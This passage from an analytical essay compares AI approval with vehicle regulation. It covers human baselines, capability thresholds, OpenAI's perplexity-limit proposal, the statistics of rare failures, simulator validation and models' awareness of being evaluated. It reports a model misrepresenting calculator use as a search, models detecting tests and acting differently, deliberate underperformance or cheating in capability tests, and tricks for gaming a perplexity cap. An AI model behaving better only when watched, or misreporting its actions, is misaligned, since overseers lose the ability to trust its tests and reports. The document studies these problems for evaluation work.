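The laboratory trial also shows how hard it would be to require such evidence before release. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight-week trial ended, and the results appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not suitably estimate the worst case, and current models are far more capable than those of mid-2025. Companies can run smaller trials before release, but according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

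### Members of one profession

A product with a single job is most naturally compared with a person who does that job. A hospital could judge the triage tool against a competent and careful triage nurse, much as Regulation 157 sets a careful driver as the standard for a car. Senior nurses could rate 500 past cases, and the hospital could count how often the tool and an ordinary nurse each rated as minor a case that the senior nurses had rated as serious.

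The nurse in the department can see the patient, though, while the tool is given only the notes. A fairer test compares nurses who have the tool with nurses who don't. This is an uplift study in which uplift is the desired result.

Professional exams were designed for people, which limits their use as a ready-made comparison for general-purpose AI. Someone who passes a nursing exam has usually also spent years around patients and knows to fetch a doctor when something looks wrong, so the exam can leave much of this out. A model can pass the same exam without any of the other abilities that people who pass usually have.

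A developer also cannot combine professions into a standard for the general model. McDermid, Jia and Habli give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home the main danger is hurting a frail person, while in the factory it is probably hurting the maintenance staff. A good carer is therefore an obvious reference for the robot in the care home but useless as one in the factory. The same problem applies to a model that people use as both a nurse's aide and a programmer.

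### An earlier model

A developer can compare its new model with an earlier one instead of with a human. The EU's Code of Practice allows this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer", and *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts earlier models' scores as a reference when a human comparison isn't feasible. Both models can take the same test under the same conditions, which is almost impossible to arrange for a model and a person. If people have used the earlier model widely for a year without serious harm, that record is some evidence about real use, which a laboratory study cannot provide.

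Comparing a new model with an old one shows only whether risk has increased. If the old model was unsafe and nobody noticed, an equally unsafe new model could pass. The world may also have changed since the old model's release, for instance because criminals have learned to use AI better. The comparison is least useful at the frontier, where developers release models because they are more capable than the last ones.

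Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed if each developer compares its model only with the previous one. Suppose each of five successive models multiplies an amateur's chance of success by 1.4. Each step might look modest, but the total increase is 1.4^5, or more than fivefold. A regulator can catch this by comparing every model with a fixed reference, such as what people could do in 2022 with a search engine. But a developer could fairly reply that holding back its model achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is already available. Regulators therefore need the fixed reference to measure how much risk AI has added in total, and a comparison with the latest rival model to measure how much one more release adds.

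### How companies set capability thresholds

Company safety frameworks turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's first framework defined "critical capability levels" as points at which a model may pose heightened risk without further mitigation. Two of these levels covered models that could enable non-experts to develop known biological threats easily or enable experts to develop novel ones. Others covered models that could fully automate cyberattacks, acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, or significantly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's early framework covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

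The company first describes a worrying capability in words, then chooses tests that stand in for it and decides which results would be a warning. It repeats the tests as models improve, preferably with a margin that leaves time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Crossing the threshold differs from a car failing its test, because the company can still release the model with stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's trials, for example, Claude Opus 4 notably improved novices' performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to Anthropic's decision to place the model under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" rules.

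Most of these thresholds use a vague human reference point. Whether a non-expert can develop a threat "easily" depends on whether the non-expert is a biology student or someone who has never studied biology, and on how many weeks of work count as easy. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to measure part of this for one type of user.

Two developers can also set different thresholds for the same harm, because no outside body fixes the acceptable level of risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. This is sensible, but it lets each developer decide what is unacceptable, including for people who never use its products.

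The frameworks need a second pass mark for safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's early safeguard levels called for keeping incidents below a prescribed number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the gravest harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to intervene, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was harmed. A developer could then set a target for events that are far less serious than a disaster and common enough to count and learn from.

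### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

All of these references help someone decide about one model, but limits could also apply to AI in general. In November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

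Human ability is a minimum standard for a car, and no regulator minds if the car greatly exceeds it, since a car that brakes in a tenth of a second poses no threat to the regulator. OpenAI's proposal instead uses human ability as the starting point for an upper limit, because a much more capable general model might do things that its supervisors could neither understand nor stop.

**Perplexity.** OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

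log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text.

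OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the figures for 13 of the company's models a week earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Unlike many benchmarks, the measure has no top score that models soon reach, although Pachocki says nobody knows how low it can go.

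**Objections to perplexity.** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit based on pretraining scores misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart.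 A limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could meanwhile keep looking for better training methods to use when the limit loosened. Vladimir Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

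Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick is to move half of every probability onto nonsense tokens. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity, enough to cancel more than four years of progress at the recent rate if OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms. Anyone who told the software to ignore the nonsense tokens would get the original model back. An auditor with access to the model would probably catch both tricks, but might find it harder to judge an unusual training method that happened to raise perplexity.

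These objections are stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than against limiting it at all. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown would provide more time and companies could amend a flawed standard later. Kaplan likewise treats the drawbacks as problems that a complete set of limits would have to mitigate. A cap would also restrain companies more now than in 2024, because pretraining is improving quickly again.

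Perplexity also has no human reference, since it ranks models against one another. People could take the same test, but guessing the next fragment of OpenAI's code is not what people usually mean by human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. To set a limit relative to people, somebody would have to match perplexity scores with results on other tests, and would again need human baselines.

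According to Constantin, OpenAI itself says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A more direct test would therefore measure how well people supervise a model. Researchers could plant 100 hidden faults in a model's work, give skilled reviewers their usual tools and time, and count how many the reviewers find. If the number fell sharply from one model to the next, that would be a good reason to stop, regardless of any change in perplexity.

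### When one model serves millions of people

A regulator might require a model to make mistakes on a task no more often than a careful professional does. That standard might still be too low if the model does the work of thousands of professionals.

If 10,000 hospitals each have their own triage nurse, and each nurse has a 1% chance of having a blind spot for a certain rare kind of heart attack, about 100 hospitals will have the problem. If all 10,000 instead use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of having this blind spot, the expected number of affected hospitals is still 100, but either none or all of them will be affected. Comparing average error rates doesn't distinguish these two situations.

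The harms often do more than add up. If they only added up, a regulator could reasonably be indifferent between them. When one hospital makes a mistake, a neighbouring hospital may notice it or take the patients, but this is less likely if both rely on the same model. Second opinions also lose much of their value. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of cases will both miss one case in 10,000. If both rely on the same model, they could both miss as many as one in 100. Safety engineers use the term "common mode failure" for systems failing in the same way at the same time, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the concept to assess the safeguards around AI models. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the ways a general-purpose model could cause severe or catastrophic harm.

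The more a model is used, the more mistakes it will make, even if those mistakes are uncorrelated. If its medical advice is as accurate as a doctor's but it gives ten times as much, it will make ten times as many mistakes. Some of the people it harms would have been better off asking nobody. But other users had no doctor to ask, and it would be unfair to count the model's mistakes without also counting the people it helped.

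A defender of the human standard can reply that regulators compare vehicle fleets with a human driver even though every car with the same software has the same blind spots. Shared software also lets the company correct every car with one update, whereas retraining 10,000 nurses would take much longer.

This reply is correct but incomplete. If a faulty update could make every car in a city brake at once, a good average crash rate would not make the fleet acceptable, so comparison with a careful driver is an incomplete standard for cars too. But a flaw in a car's driving software usually causes separate crashes, each involving a few people on roads that the regulator knows about, and the regulator can take the whole fleet off those roads. A flaw in a general-purpose model may cause mistakes in hospitals, banks and software companies at once. Each sector's regulator would see only the mistakes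 in its own sector, and might find them no worse than those humans make.

A regulator could still compare a model's individual decisions with those of humans, and also limit how much may depend on any one model. For example, it could require whoever checks a model's most serious decisions not to use that model for the check.

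## Rare failures and how many tests it takes to rule them out

The fourth premise of the approval argument is that there are enough tests to put an upper limit on how often rare failures happen. With too few tests, even a good pass mark is of little use, because no one can tell whether a system meets it. Statisticians can calculate how many tests are needed, and for the most serious failures it is usually more than anyone can run.

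### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

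*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, testers would get a failure-free result less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

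Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, because the 3 becomes 4.6. Lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials at any confidence level.

### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, an automated fleet would have to drive about 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same hundred cars could pass the equivalent test for injuries in two months if they injured nobody.

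The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car as safe as the human average would have about three deaths over that distance, so it would have none only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would have none about 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe about 74%. Once deaths occur, testers have to compare the car's death rate with the human rate, which takes much longer. If the car's rate is 20% lower, its maker would need more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating at 95% confidence that the car is safer.

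Waymo's cars had covered nearly 275 million driverless miles by June 2026, but they drove them on public roads with passengers, too late to inform a decision about release. Strigini (2025) also points out, in a post to a mailing list for safety engineers titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND argument assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. A regulator who restarted the mile count after every software update would probably never finish.

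### Running the hard situations more often

Most of those miles would be uneventful. Engineers can avoid driving them by testing dangerous situations directly and weighting the results by exposure. The failure rate per mile is the sum of *e* × *f* over all situations, where *e* is the exposure (the number of times a situation occurs per mile) and *f* is the chance that the car fails in it.

Suppose dangerously close cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles, and a regulator will accept at most one death per 100 million miles from them. The car may then cause a death in at most one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a death can support that claim, instead of 300 million miles on the road. If the catalogue contained 100 equally common situations, 3,000 clean runs of each would support a limit of one death per 100 million miles from all of them combined.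 At one second per run, those 300,000 runs would take three and a half days on a single processor.

This large reduction in testing depends on knowing *e*. If close cut-ins actually happen every 10,000 miles, the same runs support only a limit ten times as high, and further simulation would not reveal the mistake. Leaving a situation out of the catalogue has the same effect as setting its exposure to zero. Conditions also tend to occur together, as ice and darkness do in winter, so engineers can't multiply their separate frequencies. Wiesbrock proposes writing down how common each condition is and how it depends on the others, then having software calculate how often they occur together. For roads, engineers can check these figures against traffic recordings.

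### The same arithmetic for a model

If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A billion uses could still produce about 300,000 failures. To reduce the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

The expected number of failures also depends on what the developer counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure probability by the expected number of queries, but for several definitions of failure. One model, GPT-OSS, gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time. These count as failures under the broadest definition but not the strictest.

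Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and it passes all 520 prompts in a benchmark. That result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the developer learns very little.

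Skilled attackers can get more evidence from each attempt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, so a single failure to break a model favours "safe" by nine to one. If the campaign broke 85% of safe models instead, a failure would favour "safe" by only 1.5 to one. The developer therefore needs to know how often the attackers succeed against safe models as well as unsafe ones, which is hard to measure when nobody can say for certain which frontier models are safe.

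### Forecasting from the worst test results

Counting failures loses information, because a model's answers vary at random. A model may refuse one harmful request every time and another only 999 times in 1,000, but a single test of each would probably show two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. It then uses these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

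They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that the top score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. This means that when *p* is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by about the same proportion each time. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−4.5, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400.

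For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

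The average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands. The worst misses were probably for very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, although a model could give the same help in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only about 1.5-fold. That is encouraging, but nobody has checked such a forecast against a billion real queries.

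Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of a harmful answer to each query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly would need. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. This is the same method as running extra cut-ins, except that the weights are exact, because software can calculate the probability of any answer under both versions of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used only the original model and repeatedly shifted sampling towards partly written answers that seemed to be heading for a failure.

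Angell and colleagues also used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the highest risk in the rest, and the predictions matched well. But the queries were rewordings of 309 requests and were divided at random, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method to agents, and fine-tunes them so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

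None of these methods can supply the exposure of the queries, meaning how often each kind occurs in real use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on school mathematics problems that a model tended to get wrong. They knew how to weight the results to correct for this because they had generated the problems from templates and made every combination equally likely. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They had to invent a distribution of artificial prompts, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution they chose. They warn against treating the figures as rates in real use.

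### Replaying real conversations

A company with a model already on the market has a better source of exposure in its users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. A grading model counted bad answers of 20 kinds. Because the conversations were a random sample of eligible traffic, the share of bad answers was a direct forecast of the rate after release. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business customers and conversations with attached files.

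OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But where rates changed by at least 1.5 times, which is when a developer most needs a warning, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

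Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Extending the method to rarer behaviour will be harder. OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate would still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### What breaks the calculation

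**Trials that are not independent.** Suppose the 10,000 clean conversations are 100 versions each of 100 situations. If all versions of a situation pass or fail together, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. Usually the results are only partly correlated. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per situation and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *r* = 0.1, the 10,000 conversations count as about 917 independent trials, and a billion uses could produce up to about 3.3 million failures instead of 300,000.

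Failures cluster in practice. For one of Kim and colleagues' templates, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7, so a test set without that fraction would have made the model look far more reliable than it was. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that independence is a fair assumption when software effectively resets between tasks, but not for an agent whose memory and earlier actions carry over.

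The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for queries drawn at random from the same source as the tests, but an attacker looks for the worst query. Angell and colleagues found that one request for ways to spread xenophobia had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. When another model reworded the request 25 times, without any special tricks, one version had a 19% chance. Repeating a request also raises the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, so their forecasts probably understate the risk from those who do.

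People may use a model differently after release, and developers cannot tell from old conversations what people will attempt with a new ability. This mattered little for GPT-5.4. With a perfect simulation of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But GPT-5.4 was a fairly modest step from the previous model, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming the same after a sudden jump in ability. Developers would then have to rely more on data gathered after release.

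Some harms are so large that one event is too many. Suppose a regulator wants at most a 1% chance of even one catastrophe in a billion uses. The probability per use must then be below 10^−11. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 billion tests without a catastrophe.

Engineers often reduce the number of tests they need by combining safeguards. If an attack has to get past two safeguards that fail independently, and each misses one attack in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. To support that figure, testers need about 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a miss, instead of 3 million of the pair. But safeguards don't always fail independently. A cleverly worded request could defeat both a model and an input filter built on that model.

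Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. One example is a test showing that a model still cannot perform a necessary step in making a weapon, because such a test doesn't depend on estimating how often the harm occurs.

### Harms common enough to measure

These difficulties matter much less for the most common harms. Wrong answers, flattery and false accounts of what a model has done are frequent enough to count. At the real rate of calculator hacking, 100,000 conversations would contain about 35 cases. For a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, about 300 independent tests are enough for a result with no failures to be informative. Similarly, regulators can measure a car fleet's rate of minor crashes long before its rate of deaths.

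So we could reasonably expect developers to forecast the rates of common failures and publish the results after release, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Outsiders could make rougher forecasts. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

Counting failures leaves out harms that are rare but enormous, such as a model helping with a biological attack, and behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, such as an attempt to escape human control. It also leaves out correlated failures, such as a flaw that affects millions of users on the same day. A method that grades one answer at a time could also miss harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence. The EU's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological attacks and loss of control, so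 counting failures works worst for some of the risks that led lawmakers to regulate frontier models.

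## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Enough tests without a failure can put an upper bound on how often a system fails under test conditions. To conclude anything about use, a tester also has to assume that the system behaves the same way outside the test, which is the fifth premise of the approval argument. In driving, the main threat to this premise is an unrealistic test environment. A simulator with the wrong tyre friction will give wrong results however many times engineers run it. Tests of general-purpose AI can be unrealistic too, and a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

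### How a manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible

Regulation 185 and the parallel global text call for evidence from simulators, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run a hundred thousand dangerous cut-ins, but its results are only as accurate as its physics model. Track tests use real tyres and sensors but artificial traffic. Public roads have real traffic, but testers cannot reproduce the same conditions for a second run.

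The manufacturer has to document each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that simulate the road, the sensors and the car. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written for the simulation company rFpro, the draft global text requires the manufacturer to state what the toolchain is suitable for, its limitations and assumptions, and its sources of uncertainty. The manufacturer must also estimate the numerical error and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The drafters set no minimum accuracy and say only that quality should be proportionate to risk. A crude simulator might be good enough to check whether a car signals before changing lanes, but not whether it can stop for a child.

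In comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, objected that the rules cover the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulator but don't specify how much validation is enough. The second objection seems stronger, since two authorities could look at the same comparison and reach opposite conclusions. The problem also arises outside automated driving. A UN workshop on using virtual tests in other vehicle regulations took Regulation 185 as one starting point, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the issues the workshop left open included credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

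The authority may check the manufacturer's results by requiring demonstrations, audits or additional testing, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft global text by the law firm Sidley. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, although the draft leaves that decision to each country.

In April 2026, the drafters discussed how confirmatory testing should work. Under a European Commission proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the assessor chooses scenarios after considering the ODD, the system description and the claims in the safety case. The tests may take place in simulation and may fall inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed letting the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for results on them. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions and parameter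 ranges of tests the manufacturer had already run. Another SAE proposal describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, but exempts road tests because nobody can replicate them precisely.

An authority that reruns a test in the manufacturer's own simulator can catch a false report or a lucky choice of parameters, but any flaw in the simulator will also affect the rerun. If the simulator models friction wrongly, for example, only a physical test can show it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the research, warns against treating results as independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors.

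### A car that did better on the road than in simulation

*Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through a full comparison for a car with a lane-keeping assistant. The researchers applied their method to driver assistance under an older rule, UN Regulation 79, but meant it as a blueprint for automated driving.

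The team drove the car through real bends and recreated them in a simulator. In each run they measured how close the edge of the car came to the lane line, and a car that touched the line failed. They used 17 combinations of speed and cornering force and repeated each at least twice, because even the real car's results varied somewhat between runs.

The car passed 16 of the 17 combinations on the road but only 10 in simulation. The simulated car mostly ran 0.1 to 0.3 metres closer to the line than the real one. The team counted a combination as passed if at least half of its runs were clean, and a stricter rule would have produced more failures on the road.

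A regulator can accept this kind of simulator error, because failing a car that deserved to pass costs the manufacturer money but endangers nobody. Passing a car that should fail matters much more, so the team estimated the error in both directions and used the estimates to correct later simulations. Suppose the simulator shows a clearance of 0.15 metres on a new stretch of road but, based on the road tests, may overstate clearance by up to 0.30 metres. The real car could then be 0.15 metres over the line, so the assessor should fail it.

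In this case the simulator hardly ever overstated the clearance, and never by more than about 0.04 metres. When the team simulated 62 more stretches of road, the car passed 30 of them, and the correction changed the result on only one.

The correction assumes that the simulator's errors on new roads will be similar to those on the old ones, and the 17 combinations left gaps at low speeds and in gentle bends. Even so, this is about as good as evidence from simulation gets. The engineers know roughly how large the simulator's error is, and in which direction, because they could put the same car through the same bend in simulation and in reality.

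### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues first systematically measured evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

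Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, some from tests that developers use in their recent system cards (the reports they publish about a model's testing). They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models. OpenAI's scores went from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best current scores are probably higher.

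The scores depend a good deal on method. Questions that worked well on one model worked almost no better than chance on another, so the researchers chose a separate set for each. Every model also rated real transcripts with replies by Claude as more like real use than those with replies by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, so a comparison that doesn't control for this can end up measuring that model's style.

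Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. They treat this as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted, on the untested assumption that models answer honestly.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it distinguishes tests from real use without asking it. They train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), concluded from similar probes that models may readily identify current tests of deception as artificial. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

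### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest evidence about behaviour comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Li and colleagues, who compiled these figures, regard them as minimums because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but there was no obvious sign that they were unaware of being tested.

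Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this doesn't show that recognising the test causes the safer behaviour. A crudely written test may be both easy to recognise and easy to pass. To find the cause, researchers have to alter a model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

Some researchers have done this by steering, which means altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Abdelnabi and Salem steered models in 2025, and Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 and later, in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7. Safety-relevant behaviour shifted in each case. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effects Abdelnabi and Salem found differed between models in both direction and size.

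Others have edited the written reasoning instead, and their results conflict. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to reasoning models with downloadable weights and found at most small effects on the answers.

Researchers largely agree that models can recognise tests but disagree about how much this undermines the results. Li and colleagues argue that results from an easily recognised benchmark are only conditionally valid, and that any safety case based on them must allow for the model behaving differently in use. Someone less worried could cite the small effects Knecht found and question whether developers should discount evidence because of an ability that models may rarely act on.

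Neither kind of experiment settles this. Deleting a remark from the written reasoning may leave the recognition itself intact, so we would expect a small effect whether or not recognition affects behaviour. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions one. Steering may change more than recognition, including how cautious the model is in general, so a large effect is hard to interpret.

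Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In capability tests, it may deliberately underperform or cheat to get a higher score.

It helps to ask how large the distortion could be. Take a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a conversation as real. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 implies. It can then misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations, so the tests understate the problem by a factor of four. With 99% of tests flagged and 1% of real conversations, the factor is 99. In general it is

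(1 − share of real conversations flagged) / (1 − share of tests flagged).

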